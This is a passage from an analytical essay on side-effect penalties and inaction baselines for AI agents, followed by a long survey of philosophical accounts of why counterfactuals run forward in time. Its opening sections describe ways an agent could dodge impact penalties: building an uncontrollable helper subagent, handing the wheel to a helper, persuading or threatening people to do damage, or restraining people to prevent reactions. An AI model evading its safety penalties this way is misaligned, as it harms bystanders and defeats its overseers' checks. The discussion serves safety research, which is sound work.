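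In the discussion below that post, Krakovna objected that a stepwise baseline without rollouts misses all delayed effects, so it unsurprisingly misses a helper too. With rollouts, she argued, the agent should be penalized when it creates the helper, because the helper acts in one predicted future and does not exist in the other. She thought the penalty had failed in the example both because the red-button reward counted only presses by the original robot and because the helper never went near the button. A designer could include rewards that a helper cannot avoid collecting, such as a reward for reaching any state other than the one just before the helper existed.

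Armstrong replied in a comment on the same post that this would require a general way to identify a helper, which is an unsolved and perhaps unsolvable problem. Krakovna answered that the designer only has to recognise the earlier state. Armstrong's other point is harder to dismiss. A penalty for creating the helper deters the agent only if it exceeds the penalty for doing the job in some safer way, and a capable helper can control its effects so finely that creating it may be the useful action with the lowest penalty.

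Krakovna agreed that the comparison matters and pointed out another reason for an agent to build a helper. On a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so an agent that is driving can be penalized every time it steers round a bend. An agent that hands the wheel to a helper and goes idle is penalized only when it creates the helper. After that, the branch point effectively stays at the moment the agent created the helper.

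A helper might also try to behave well only in the predicted futures. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes a helper that protects the agent's measured abilities as long as the agent follows the policy assumed in the rollouts, and otherwise does whatever the agent built it to do. This defeats rollouts based on a policy the agent doesn't follow. But if the rollouts assume noops and the agent takes only noops, the helper can't tell the prediction from reality.

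The initial inaction baseline is harder to evade with a helper, because the agent never built anything in the comparison world and cannot change that by going idle later. How much this helps depends on the deviation measure. Armstrong and Levinstein's early proposal compares the answers to a very large number of questions about the world, and Naiff and Goel give the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange as examples. Under this measure, a shift in the closing price counts in full whether the agent or its helper caused it.

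Measures of the agent's own abilities can miss the effects of a helper it builds. In another of Armstrong's worlds, the agent starts eight turns from a red button and is penalised for getting any closer. Its safe route to the goal takes 28 turns. A helper can take the direct route in nine, so building one is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 19 turns and incurs no penalty. The helper can walk right past the red button while the agent's own distance stays at eight. The agent avoids the penalty only if it can't give the helper orders. If it could tell the helper to step onto the button, its own ability would rise and so would the penalty, so the measure favours helpers that it can't control.

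A penalty on losing abilities is harder to evade. For example, an agent that gives its legs to the helper can no longer reach the button itself, so it incurs the penalty.

| What the deviation measure tracks | Does a helper defeat it under plain stepwise inaction? | Under initial inaction? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the world | Yes | No |
| Abilities the agent loses, as in relative reachability | Yes | No |
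| Abilities the agent gains, as attainable utility partly does | Yes | Mostly |

On relative reachability, Naiff and Goel add the qualification that an agent that has gained enough power through a helper can change the world a great deal and still reach most of the states it could reach before. Turner, who helped develop attainable utility, replied to *Appendix* that making a formal measure track an agent's real power was "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement".

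### People as helpers

Naiff and Goel note that an agent could persuade a person to do the work instead of building a helper. It is hard to write a penalty that treats the two cases differently. A reader of *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* compared the problem to deciding whether parents are responsible when their son breaks a vase. The answer depends on many things, including the son's age, and a simple distance between two states includes none of them.

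Krakovna and colleagues describe the baseline as a filter that removes outcomes the agent did not cause. People's reactions to the agent are difficult to filter. Suppose the agent moves a vase from a high shelf to a low table, and a visitor smashes it. The visitor chose to smash the vase, but could not have done so if the agent had left it on the shelf.

The vase is still on its shelf in the initial inaction baseline, so the agent is penalized for what the visitor did. This gives it a reason to stop visitors from reacting to anything it does, by locking the door or, in the extreme case, by keeping people from acting at all. Researchers call this clinginess, because the agent prevents other people from having effects as well as limiting its own. The plain stepwise baseline already includes the visitor's decision once the vase is on the table, so the agent isn't penalized for it. An agent that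 wants the vase broken can then persuade or threaten someone else into breaking it.

Rollouts fall between the two. When the agent moves the vase, it is penalised for the visitor's predicted reaction, and afterwards it has no reason to restrain anyone. Before it acts, though, it will favour actions after which people are likely to change less. It could leave fragile things out of reach, which seems fine, or it could arrange things so that nobody can respond.

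One defence of counting people's reactions is that controlling people to prevent those reactions is itself an enormous effect. People go about their lives in the baseline world, so a world in which they can't should be very far from it. But this deters the agent only if the deviation measure counts lost freedom and gives it more weight than the reactions the agent prevents. Ignoring reactions instead requires a way to distinguish forcing someone at gunpoint to break a vase from doing something after which they choose to break it. It is hard to see how a designer could draw that line without deciding which kinds of influence are acceptable, and impact penalties are meant to avoid such judgements.

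### Starting from the present

Naiff and Goel call the version that branches at the present moment the future-inaction baseline. When considering an action at time t, the agent compares the future in which it takes the action and then stops with the future in which it stops immediately. With a perfect model, this is the same calculation as for the stepwise baseline with rollouts, except that the agent does it before acting. It therefore gives the same wrong answer at the red light.

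Naiff and Goel list two weaknesses. First, whenever the task is dangerous to interrupt, the comparison future contains an accident, as on the winding road. Second, the prediction has to extend far enough to include delayed effects, but the definition doesn't specify how far.

Naiff and Goel also consider letting the agent choose a whole plan for the next τ steps and comparing it with τ steps of inaction. This applies the initial inaction baseline to a short window starting at the present. It encourages offsetting within the window and misses delayed effects beyond it. They think this may be a good compromise. An agent should close a door it has just opened, but reversing something it did years ago could harm people who have since made plans around it.

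At the red light, a window that extends past the crossing gives the right result. The plan to accelerate, brake and wait leaves the pedestrian as safe as staying parked would, while the plan to drive through does not. However, the agent has to keep the same window until it ends. If it opens a new one while the car is moving, the comparison future again includes a collision, so driving on incurs no penalty.

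Each comparison in this example is a sound forward counterfactual. When the car is moving, the pedestrian would get hurt if the agent did nothing. A physical explanation of why counterfactuals run forward would presumably apply equally to a branch at that moment and one at deployment, so it would not reveal the mistake. The mistake comes from choosing a new branch point at every step and adding up the results.

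Let H(k) be 1 if the pedestrian gets hurt when the agent acts for k steps and then stops acting, and 0 otherwise. For the agent that brakes, H(0) is 0, H(1) is 1 and H(2) is 0. The initial inaction baseline compares H(2) with H(0), which are equal. The stepwise baseline compares H(1) with H(0), and then H(2) with H(1). If improvements reduced the penalty, the stepwise total would also be zero, since (1 − 0) + (0 − 1) = 0, and the intermediate terms would cancel in the same way over any number of steps. But the penalties described above are never reduced for improvements, so the total is 1 if only losses count and 2 if every difference counts. To reward improvements, the designer would have to specify which changes are improvements, which again requires value judgements. The designer could instead reduce the penalty whenever the agent moves the world back towards where it would have been without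 the agent, but this is equivalent to the initial inaction baseline and again gives the agent a reason to put the vase back on the belt.

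## Lewis's explanation by small breaches of law, and why it fails

Inaction baselines hold the past fixed by stipulation, as Lewis's recipe for counterfactuals did. In the same 1979 paper, Lewis looked for a rule that would hold the past fixed without referring to past or future. If such a rule worked, a designer could define the baseline as the world most like ours in which the agent did nothing, and the forward direction of impact would follow from contingent facts about our world.

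### Nixon and the button

Lewis uses "possible world" to mean a complete way things could have gone. On his theory, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C happens in the closest worlds where A happens, meaning the ones most similar to the actual world.

Bennett (1984), in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, recalls an objection that he and Kit Fine had each raised. Suppose that in 1972 President Nixon had a button that would have started a nuclear war, and he never pressed it. Most people would agree that if he had pressed it, there would have been a war. But a world where he presses it and the current fails in the wire seems much more like ours than a world with a nuclear war, so Lewis's theory appears to give the wrong answer.

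Lewis replied that offhand impressions of similarity are the wrong guide. He proposed four criteria, in order of importance:

1. Avoid large, scattered and varied breaches of our laws of nature.
2. Make the region of space and time that matches our world exactly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local breaches of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity.

He also assumed, for the sake of argument, that the laws are deterministic in both directions, so that the complete state of the world at one time fixes its state at every other time. So if a world always obeys our laws but differs from ours at one moment, it differs at every moment. A world where Nixon presses the button can therefore share some of our history exactly only if it breaks one of our laws somewhere. Lewis called such a breach a miracle. He compared four candidate worlds.

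| World | What happens | Breaches of our laws | Exact match with our history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful | A different past leads Nixon to press the button | None | Nowhere |
| War | A few extra neurons fire, Nixon presses the button and war follows | One small | The past until just before the press |
| Dead wire | As in War, but the current dies in the wire | Two small | The same as War |
| Clean-up | Nixon presses the button, then every effect of the press vanishes | One small, one large | Everything except a few moments |

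War is the closest. Clean-up fails on the first criterion, Lawful on the second and Dead wire on the third. Dead wire looks more like our peaceful history than War does, but that resemblance carries little weight.

Clean-up needs a large breach because the press has so many effects. The wire is warmer, Nixon remembers what he did, and light reflected from his thumb is on its way to the moon. Each of these effects needs its own correction before the world is exactly like ours again. Lewis thought events typically leave many separate traces like these, and he held that many different combinations of them would each be enough, given the laws, to guarantee that the event took place. His example was a wave spreading from a point, where he thought any small sample of the wave determines what happened at the source. Far fewer independent combinations of facts before an event would guarantee it.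 If so, a world can diverge from ours through a small breach but needs a large one to converge with it, and the closest worlds will share our past.

### Gretta's egg

Clean-up starts out like our world, departs from it and returns. Lewis did not consider a world that differs from ours throughout the past and then has the same future as ours. In *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, Elga shows how to make one with a single small breach of law.

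1. At 8:00 Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan. By 8:05 the egg is cooked.
2. Take the exact state of the world at 8:05 and reverse the velocity of every particle. The laws now run the kitchen's recent history backwards. The egg gives its heat back to the pan, and vibrations in the pan and sound waves in the air converge to throw it up into its shell, which closes around it.
3. This takes extraordinary coordination. Of all the microstates that look like a cooked egg in a pan, only a tiny share lead to an egg that uncooks itself. They lie in specks and thin strands among the others, so almost every neighbouring microstate leads to an egg that just sits there and cools.
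4. Now move a few molecules in the pan very slightly. They knock their neighbours off course, the disturbance spreads, and the converging waves never form. The egg stays in the pan.
5. Reverse all the velocities again. This gives a state for 8:05 that differs from the actual one in only a few molecules, but in its lawful past nobody cracked an egg into the pan.

Suppose a world follows that altered past until 8:05, when a small breach puts the few molecules where they are in our world, and that it matches ours exactly from then on. By Lewis's criteria, this world, which is Elga's, is as close to ours as the one in which a few neurons fire just before 8:00 and Gretta puts the egg back in the fridge. Each has one small breach and shares a long stretch of our history, before the breach in the fridge world and after it in Elga's. If the two are equally close, it is no longer true that there would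 have been no cooked egg at 8:05 if Gretta hadn't cracked the egg, because Elga's world contains one.

A world that shares our future may even be closer to ours than one that shares our past. Pruss (2003), in *David Lewis's Counterfactual Arrow of Time*, points out that the universe probably has more future than past, so a world that shares our future matches more of our history. He adds that it would be absurd for everyday counterfactuals to depend on cosmology in this way.

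In Elga's world, the egg formed in the pan long ago as a puddle of rotten slime and gradually became fresher. Gretta remembers cracking it, and a neighbour's videotape shows her doing so, but both records came from equally unlikely coincidences in how particles moved. All these misleading traces arose lawfully and already exist at 8:05. Lewis had expected that a world like this would need a large breach at that time to produce them.

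Entropy explains why so small a change is enough. Cooking an egg raises entropy, and a slight disturbance usually doesn't stop this. Run backwards in time, the same process lowers entropy, which happens only if an enormous number of particles move in exactly the right way. A small change ruins this coordination, and the affected region grows the further back one goes. Elga expects the same for milk mixing into coffee, glass shattering and balloons popping, since in all of these the parts interact strongly. The many traces Lewis relied on come from processes of this kind, so they don't prevent a small change at a later time from leading to a different past.

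Pruss also found a simple mistake in the wave example. Suppose an event releases an amount of energy E, which spreads out as a wave. If we divide the wave into samples, replace one with a weaker one, and run the laws backwards, the total energy is less than E, so the source must have released less than E. All the other samples are unchanged, so they did not guarantee the original event.

### The best reply on Lewis's behalf

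Lewis's defenders can say that Elga chose an unfair antecedent (the "if" part of the conditional). "Gretta didn't crack the egg" describes something that failed to happen, so it could be true because Gretta had no hands or because the egg was already broken. Someone who says it normally means that there was a whole egg and she left it whole. If we put that into the antecedent, Elga's world no longer satisfies it, because that world never contained a whole egg.

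Pruss, who sets out this reply, thinks it has some force, but Lewis could not use it, because he meant his theory to cover antecedents of every kind. Restricting the theory to positive events doesn't solve the problem either. In another of Pruss's examples, a steel ball has hung for months one metre above an elastic pad. Several torches burn through the cable, and the ball falls and rebounds to 0.9 metres. At the moment of greatest compression, the pad holds about 90% of the energy the ball had at the start, and the other 10% has become heat and vibration.

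If we run the laws backwards from there, the energy in the pad, the heat and the vibration together lift the ball to one metre. If a small breach first removes 22% of the pad's energy, the total is 0.78 × 90% + 10%, or about 80%, and the ball reaches only 0.8 metres. So a world in which the ball is at 0.8 metres at a certain moment, and was no higher in the two seconds before, can join our future through a small breach in a rubber pad. An earlier breach could hardly achieve this, since there was nothing to cut the cable with until the torches arrived. Lewis's ranking therefore implies that if the ball had been at that height, the past would have been different.

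Here too we get a sensible answer if we say how the ball came to be there, for instance that the cable was 20 centimetres longer. But then the direction comes from our account of how it got there. Pruss argues that this is generally the case. People rarely ask what would have followed from an event unless they can imagine an earlier process that would have led to it. Nixon could have decided differently, so the question about the button makes sense. "If Queen Victoria were alive today, what would she be doing?" is puzzling until someone says whether she never died or revived in her coffin.

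This selection makes Lewis's asymmetry look like a feature of the world. An event picked at random would probably need a large breach, whether the breach came before or after it. When people choose only events that a small earlier breach could produce, it would be a further coincidence if a small later breach could produce them too. Lewis's ranking therefore gives the right answer for most everyday counterfactuals, but only because the people who chose the questions already believed that causes come first.

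Elga's and Pruss's arguments are compatible. A small later breach can easily remove an event from the past, since it only has to disrupt some delicate coordination, but it can rarely add a particular event. Whether Lewis's ranking makes counterfactual dependence run forward in time therefore depends on how much the antecedent specifies.

### Two alternatives: Bennett and Dorr

We might avoid these problems by doing without breaches of law. Bennett proposed finding the lawful world that is closest to ours at the time of the antecedent, ignoring all other times, and then running the laws from there in both directions. His theory treats forward and backtracking counterfactuals alike. He thought that if a pebble had rolled when it didn't, the entire previous history of the world would have had to be different.

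Bennett did not see cases like the quarrel between Jim and Jack as a problem. He argued that the two conclusions conflict because one line of reasoning keeps Jack's anger and ignores Jim's pride, while the other does the reverse. If we keep all the facts about today that we can, Jim has probably forgotten the quarrel and Jack is still angry. Bennett also observed that Lewis's theory itself involves backtracking. On that theory, if Adlai Stevenson had been president in February 1953, he would have won the election in November 1952, because a breach of law after the election would have had to be large.

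Lewis accepted a short transition between the breach and the antecedent, and hoped that nothing definite would be true about it. Tomkow and Vihvelin reply in *The Temporal Asymmetry of Counterfactuals* that his own explanation leaves no room for this transition, because if later traces fixed what happened earlier, they would fix it right up to the moment of the antecedent.

Bennett's theory has the same trouble with eggs, however. Suppose an egg has fallen and smashed, and we ask what would have been true if the largest piece of shell were a quarter of an inch to one side. Pruss points out that the world closest to ours at that time differs only in the position of this piece. If we run the laws backwards from there, the pieces don't reassemble, so in that world the shell never came from an egg. In a note added to the paper in 2011, Bennett called his theory "certainly false", though he stood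 by most of the rest of the paper.

Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, also keeps the laws but lets the past change much less. Suppose determinism is true and you did not blink a moment ago. We can't say that if you had blinked, the distant past would have been exactly the same and the laws would still have been true, because that past and those laws together imply that you didn't blink. Lewis gave up the laws, but Dorr thinks we should instead accept that the distant past would not have been exactly the same.

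His main argument concerns Frank, who has spent his career defending a deterministic law that is true. If any change to the present would have involved a breach of that law, then if someone had given Frank a glass of water during a debate, his whole career would have rested on a mistake. Frank could also stop regretting any action, however foolish, by telling himself that if he had acted differently, his life's work would have been wrong.

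Dorr argues that a lawful world can stay close to ours for a long time and then depart from it. Lewis had doubted this because small differences tend to grow into large ones, but Dorr's argument relies on that growth. In the deterministic theories that physicists take seriously, nearby states develop in similar ways for a while, so if the past is finite, a world that begins close enough to ours will stay as close as we like until the chosen moment. Small differences then grow so quickly that worlds almost identical until a roulette wheel was spun can include one for every number on the wheel. Such worlds can also differ in which neurons fire in someone's brain, and most counterfactuals about actions need no more than that. A comet hitting Washington yesterday is harder to account for, since its path would have had to differ for weeks or years.

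This shows that we can do without miracles and still keep nearly all of the past. It doesn't explain why we should keep the past rather than the future, and Dorr doesn't claim that it does. In his account, context determines a time, and we hold approximate history before that time fixed. *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Causation* (Heitmann 2024) follows David Albert and Barry Loewer in building on the Past Hypothesis to explain the direction.

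### The noop as a small breach of law

A baseline that keeps the exact past and replaces one action with a noop describes the same kind of world as War. Suppose a robot's computer obeys deterministic laws, its camera shows a vase on a belt, and its program responds with the command to lift. The robot could stand still after exactly that past only if something in the computer broke a law, as a few neurons did in Nixon's brain. This is easy to miss in the simulated worlds because the program that runs them receives each action from outside and has a rule for every action, including the noop. Pruss notes that Lewis's small miracles resemble interventions, which also cut an event off from its usual causes.

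If Lewis's explanation had worked, the designer could have left the choice of baseline to the ranking. Elga's example shows how that could let damage go unpenalized. Suppose a robot knocks a vase off a shelf, and we look for the closest world in which it didn't. One candidate is a world where the vase stays on the shelf. Another is a world where there never was a vase, the shards formed on the floor out of dust, and a small breach just after the crash makes everything match our world from then on. If the second world ranks closest, the baseline state after the breach is identical to the actual state, so any deviation measure would give zero and the robot would receive no penalty for breaking the vase. Many other kinds of irreversible damage would go unpenalized for the same reason. No known work on impact penalties discusses this problem, but it follows from Elga's argument.

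So Lewis's ranking can't provide the physical basis for a forward baseline. His older recipe still works as a stipulation, in which the designer keeps the actual history up to the branch point, inserts the noop and runs the laws forward. This requires no search through possible worlds, so the problem of the shards made of dust doesn't arise. The reply on Lewis's behalf also works well here, because "the robot stands still in front of a vase on a shelf" is a positive antecedent that leaves little open. Pruss's charge still applies, since the designer has chosen an antecedent with an obvious place for the change. That choice is reasonable when the purpose is to judge the robot's actions, but it means the designer has supplied the direction.

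The stipulated past doesn't always have to match ours exactly. If the comparison world differed from ours only microscopically before the branch point, as Dorr proposes, a measure that counts whole and broken vases would give the same result. A measure based on individual atoms would give a different one, because it would count differences that existed before the robot was built as part of the robot's impact.

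The stipulation suits a baseline better than Lewis's theory in one respect. Pruss imagines that Nixon did press the button, but a thousand independent devices along the cable cut off the signal. The natural answer is that there would have been a war if none of the devices had gone off. But stopping them all takes a thousand breaches, while keeping Nixon from pressing the button takes only one, in a single neuron. Lewis's theory therefore ranks the world where he never pressed it as closer, and in that world there is no war. A robot with many backup controllers raises the same problem. The smallest breach that keeps its arm still might be an earlier one in its camera, and the comparison would then be with a robot that never saw the vase. With a stipulated branch point, the designer can keep what the robot saw and accept the larger breach.

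## Deriving the direction from the low-entropy early universe

Elga's egg example showed that a world can easily share our future without sharing our past. The philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer respond by counting the universe's low-entropy beginning as a law of nature. A world where the egg formed in the pan out of slime then breaks a law, however few molecules differ, so it no longer counts in the comparison.

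### The three parts

Albert and Loewer call their theory the Mentaculus. Heitmann sets it out as three axioms:

1. The dynamical laws, which connect each exact state of the universe with its earlier and later states. Philosophers usually assume that these laws are deterministic.
2. The Past Hypothesis, which puts the universe in a particular low-entropy macrostate at the start.
3. A uniform probability distribution over the exact states that belong to that first macrostate.

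Together these give a probability for any large-scale statement about the world at any time. Suppose we know that A is true at one time and want the probability that B is true at another. We spread the probability evenly over the first macrostate and use the laws to evolve it forward to the time of A. We then discard every history in which A is false, rescale the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1, and follow those histories to the time of B. The probability of B is the total probability of the remaining histories in which B is true.

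The procedure is the same whether B comes before A or after it. Any difference between past and future has to come from the macrostate over which we first spread the probability. If we spread it evenly over the present macrostate instead, we would again conclude that the ice cubes in the coffee had grown.

The third axiom may need to change. Wallace (2023), in *The local quantum vacuum as the Past Hypothesis*, argues that current cosmology suggests one specific quantum state for the beginning of the universe. There would then be no range of initial states to spread probability over, so the probabilities would have to come from quantum mechanics.

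### What a different decision would change

Loewer, in *Counterfactuals and the second law*, developed the theory into an account of counterfactuals. Frisch (2005), in *Counterfactuals and the Past Hypothesis*, gives its rule for decisions. "If I were to decide D at t₀, the probability of E at t₂ would be p" is true if

P(E(t₂) | M(t₀), D(t₀), PH) = p

Here M(t₀) is the actual macrostate of the whole world at the moment of decision, and PH is the Past Hypothesis. The rule treats a decision as a tiny event, perhaps a difference in which neurons fire, that could go either way without altering the macrostate. We hold the present macrostate fixed, change the decision, and see what else differs in the histories that remain possible.

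None of these histories violates a physical law. Those in which the decision goes the other way have always differed from ours microscopically, but looked the same until now.

The large-scale past hardly changes because the present is full of records. Someone who once visited Paris has memories, photographs and credit card receipts, all of which would still exist if they decided now to snap their fingers. But if we assumed only the dynamical laws, the photographs would not be evidence of the trip, because in most exact states that contain them, they were produced by chance collisions.

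Chen, following Albert, explains how the Past Hypothesis makes records reliable. When an instrument clicks, we can infer that an electron passed through it only if the instrument was in its "ready" state beforehand. To know that it was ready, we need an earlier record, which depends on a still earlier one. The Past Hypothesis ends this regress by supplying what Chen calls the "mother of all ready states". Given a low-entropy beginning, by far the most likely explanation for a photograph of Paris is that somebody took it there.

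The theory has no Future Hypothesis, so the present contains no records of the future. Exact states that share a macrostate can also lead to different macrostates later. The macrostate just before a coin toss, for example, is compatible with many slightly different throws, about half of which end in heads. The possible large-scale histories therefore form a tree in which any point has many possible futures but almost always a single past.

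For example, suppose 1,000 equally probable exact states fit both the present macrostate and the Past Hypothesis, and the robot beside the belt lifts the vase in 600 of them.

| | Robot lifts the vase (600 states) | Robot stands still (400 states) |
|---|---|---|
| A worker put the vase on the belt at nine o'clock | 599 (99.8%) | 399 (99.8%) |
| The vase is whole at ten o'clock | 594 (99%) | 8 (2%) |

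The robot's actions make almost no difference to nine o'clock and an enormous difference to ten o'clock, although we calculated both rows the same way.

### The matching baseline

If we put the noop in place of the decision, we get a baseline:

P(future | M(t), noop, PH)

Frisch was not writing about impact measures, and no known work on them uses this formula, so the match is an inference, though a close one. The usual definitions of inaction baselines have the forward direction built into T, the distribution over later states. Here the designer could also calculate the past and would find that the noop leaves it nearly unchanged, so the direction is a result of the calculation.

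The theory supplies the laws, the Past Hypothesis (with its details left to cosmology) and the probability distribution. The designer still has to choose how coarse a description M is, which moment t to use and what counts as the noop. If t is just before the last action, the formula gives a stepwise baseline. If t is the moment of deployment and "noop" means never acting, it gives the initial inaction baseline. "Stand still", "let go of the vase" and "switch off" would each produce a valid distribution if used as the noop.

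Nobody could carry out the full calculation, since it starts with the entire universe at the Big Bang. Albert describes a shortcut that spreads the probability evenly over the present macrostate of the system we care about and runs the laws forward from there. In practice, scientists simplify further by using large-scale equations that keep discarding microscopic detail. Heitmann explains that the true distribution began in a very simple form and that, if a conjecture of David Wallace's is right, the discarded details don't affect large-scale predictions about the future. They do matter for the past, so the same shortcut fails when run backwards.

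A designer with a good forward simulator therefore already has nearly everything the formula could provide. The Past Hypothesis helps explain why the simulator works forwards and would fail in reverse, but adding it to the simulator would rarely change a prediction.

### Where the change begins

To test whether a low-entropy beginning could explain the direction of counterfactuals, Kutach wrote out a full procedure in *The Entropy Theory of Counterfactuals*. We choose a region around the supposed event and change the physical state inside it so that the event happens, while keeping the exact actual state outside. We then consider all the exact ways of filling in the region, keep only those with a low-entropy beginning, and calculate the probabilities from them.

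If a match that is still in its box had been struck, Napoleon would still have ruled France, because the history books and the historians' memories lie outside the region. Someone would also have taken the match out of the box first, since that is by far the most likely way for it to be struck. Both conclusions are sensible, and the second correctly allows a small change in the recent past.

But the procedure has two conflicting requirements, which Kutach calls locality (everything outside the region stays the same) and mundaneness (the change comes about in an ordinary way). A hand opening a matchbox sends light out of the window, so an ordinary history of striking the match would have altered the world outside the region. If we keep the outside exactly as it is, there may be no way to fill in the region that leads back to a low-entropy beginning, because even a slight mismatch would spread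 as we followed the history back through some 15 billion years.

The conflict also affects predictions about the future. Suppose a man thought about taking the morning train to the city but stayed at home. If he had been in the city this afternoon, would he have taken the train back tonight? He would probably have a return ticket if he had arrived in the ordinary way, but we have no reason to give him one if we simply insert him into a city street.

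Kutach's remedy is to relax locality and begin the change a little earlier, when the man was making up his mind. But it is hard to say how much earlier. Suppose a reliable guard has orders to press a button if he sees an explosion, and he sees one and presses it. Would the explosion still have happened if he hadn't pressed the button? If we change only his brain at the last moment, it would have. If we look for the most ordinary way for a reliable guard not to press the button, there would have been no explosion. This second answer is even harder to avoid if we replace the guard with detectors and plenty of backup systems.

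We prefer the first answer because we already think that pressing the button has no influence on the explosion. Kutach concludes that the theory is a reasonable method for evaluating many counterfactuals but fails to explain their direction, because it relies on the direction of influence to decide where the change begins. Fernandes warns more generally, in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, that if philosophers have adjusted a method until it delivers the intuitive results, it doesn't explain why those results are right, and it may be wrong wherever our intuitions are.

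A robot that lifts whatever its camera sees is a guard of this sort, so again the most ordinary history in which it stands still has no vase. The baseline formula avoids this problem as long as M(t) describes the moment just before the robot acts, when the vase is already on the belt.

### Does the tree follow from the axioms?

Frisch grants that the Past Hypothesis explains why milk mixes into coffee and doesn't separate again, but he denies that the direction of counterfactuals follows from it.

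One of Frisch's arguments concerns suppositions about large-scale events. We can't suppose that a ball is somewhere else while keeping the present macrostate, so the rule has to start from an earlier macrostate and let the difference develop. He argues that a fair test of a backward counterfactual must likewise use a later macrostate, because otherwise we have built the direction into the test ourselves.

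Let M be that later macrostate, C the supposed event and E something still earlier that did not happen either. According to the theory, M makes E very improbable, so P(E | M) is at most some tiny number ε. But the counterfactual depends on P(E | C, M), and probability theory guarantees only that

P(E | C, M) ≤ ε / P(C | M)

C did not happen, and M contains the evidence of that, so P(C | M) is also tiny. If ε and P(C | M) are both one in a billion, the limit is 1, which rules out nothing. The theory would need the later macrostate to leave far more doubt about whether C happened than about whether the earlier event E did. Frisch finds this implausible. If a billiard ball is lying in a pocket now, we should be at least as sure that it rolled in a second ago as that the cue ball struck it just before that.

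Heitmann's version of the theory offers a way around this problem. For any supposed event, it starts from the macrostate at the closest time that gives both the event and its absence a non-negligible probability. Heitmann calls this time the branch-point time. A macrostate later than the event never qualifies, because it is full of records that the event did not happen. The rule doesn't mention earlier or later, so it doesn't assume a direction, but it works only if the possible histories form a tree.

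Frisch doubts that differences in the present lead to different macrostates later. Gas released from one half of a container fills the whole container, whatever its exact state was. If someone turns a lamp on for an hour, the walls absorb the light, and once everyone has forgotten, the lamp may make no difference to any later macrostate. High-entropy macrostates include so many microstates that many different presents could lead to the same one. Adding the assumption that the world is chaotic, so that small differences grow, has two problems. Chaotic systems are generally chaotic in both directions of time, and a switch turns on a light whether or not the wiring is chaotic. Frisch concludes that the theory covers at most microscopic changes in chaotic systems.

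This gap is serious for a theory of causation but less so for a baseline, because a penalty only has to register large-scale differences where they exist. If the lamp leaves no trace by next week, a penalty of zero next week is correct, and the designer can still compare the two worlds during the hour when the lamp was on. Frisch also objects that the theory doesn't explain how we can learn about Caesar's death from a local record, such as a single history book. The baseline formula doesn't depend on that explanation, because it uses the macrostate of the whole world.

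### Influence over the unrecorded past

If only records keep the past fixed when we suppose a different present action, then past events that left no records may depend on what we do now. Suppose Atlantis existed but every trace of it has disappeared. Hardly any of the lawful histories that fit the present macrostate contain Atlantis. Suppose also that I keep my fingers still. If I had snapped them, history would almost certainly have been one of the many without Atlantis, so on Albert's account, keeping my fingers still probably helped to cause Atlantis.

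Albert accepts this and replies that nobody could ever find out. Anyone who looked at the evidence would conclude that Atlantis never existed, so no observation could count against the theory.

Stradis (2022), in *Backward Causation*, finds the reply insufficient because many small past events seem to have left no trace. If a carp splashed in the Yangtze during the Tang dynasty, that splash and countless other such events would depend on whether someone snaps their fingers today. Backward causation would then be everywhere, even if nobody could detect it.

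Stradis responds that the records of such events scatter but do not vanish. The splash makes a ripple, which startles a dragonfly, which a frog then eats. People would not recognise the well-fed frog as evidence of a carp, and the frog might have eaten a mosquito instead. But each record produces several more, and Stradis argues that their growing number makes up for their falling reliability, so the present as a whole still makes the splash highly probable.

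This is plausible for most visible events, but Stradis gives no calculation. Traces that descend only from the ripple can't carry more information about the carp than the ripple did. The extra evidence has to come from traces that left the carp by routes other than the ripple, and someone would have to show that enough of them survive in the large-scale description. Stradis concedes that a grain of dust falling on Mars might leave too few traces.

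In a harder case, the agent knows about the dependence. Frisch imagines a pianist who can't remember whether she has already played a repeated passage. She always plays the piece correctly, so if she now chooses the second ending, her choice is good evidence that she has already played the first. If her choice is the only record, then what she played a minute ago depends on what she chooses now. Stradis answers that it will not be the only record. The pianist can reliably play the piece correctly only because her brain has stored some trace of what she played, and light and air currents have carried other traces away.

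One of Albert's answers is that a second person's decision could be evidence of the same past event, in which case the two decisions would be correlated and we couldn't treat both as free. Loew (2016) replies in *The Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that two experienced firefighters may both decide to leave a burning building because they notice the same signs, yet each is still in control. Albert's better answer is that the dependence is fragile. If someone offers the pianist a million dollars to have already played the first ending, and she plays the second ending for the money, her choice is no longer evidence of which ending she played earlier. By contrast, if you decide to open a door, it opens whether you are on your way to the bank or the office.

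Loew argues that these answers undermine the theory. If we stop holding the Past Hypothesis fixed, even whether Rome existed may depend on whether I snap my fingers, despite all the ruins. But I couldn't use this dependence, because I would have no idea which choice corresponds to Rome having existed. Ignorance and fragility would explain why we can't control the past whether or not we hold the Past Hypothesis fixed, so the explanation doesn't need it.

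Loew suggests that we may do better without the low-entropy assumption. Almost any small change to the present would then give a completely different past. Rome would never have existed if I had decided differently, but if one other detail of the present had been different, Rome would have been missing whatever I decided. The past would depend extensively on our decisions, but that dependence would be extremely fragile, while the dependence of the future is often robust.

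A designer who adopted this proposal would have to explicitly exclude the past from the penalty. Otherwise the agent would be penalized for the loss of Rome whenever it moved, and the easiest way to lower the penalty would be never to differ from the noop. If the formula included the Past Hypothesis, counting the past would add very little to the penalty. The baseline for later states is practically the same either way, so a designer who compares only those states doesn't need to settle this dispute.

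### Is the direction only approximate?

Atlantis and the carp are exceptions to a rule that most people think has none. Kutach explains in *The Physical Foundations of Causation* why a theory of this type can't give a rule without exceptions. Under deterministic laws, the exact present state fixes the past just as firmly as it fixes the future. The asymmetry appears only when we describe the world coarsely, by grouping exact states together.

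The direction also can't come from anything local. Kutach imagines gas escaping from a sealed canister into a tank that also contains several leaky canisters. In a film of this played backwards, the gas gathers into the one canister that doesn't leak, just before its lid closes. No law about how particles affect their neighbours would pick out that canister. The behaviour makes sense only given the special state in which the gas started, which is where the reversed film ends.

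For a baseline, this means that the direction appears only if the deviation measure ignores individual particles.

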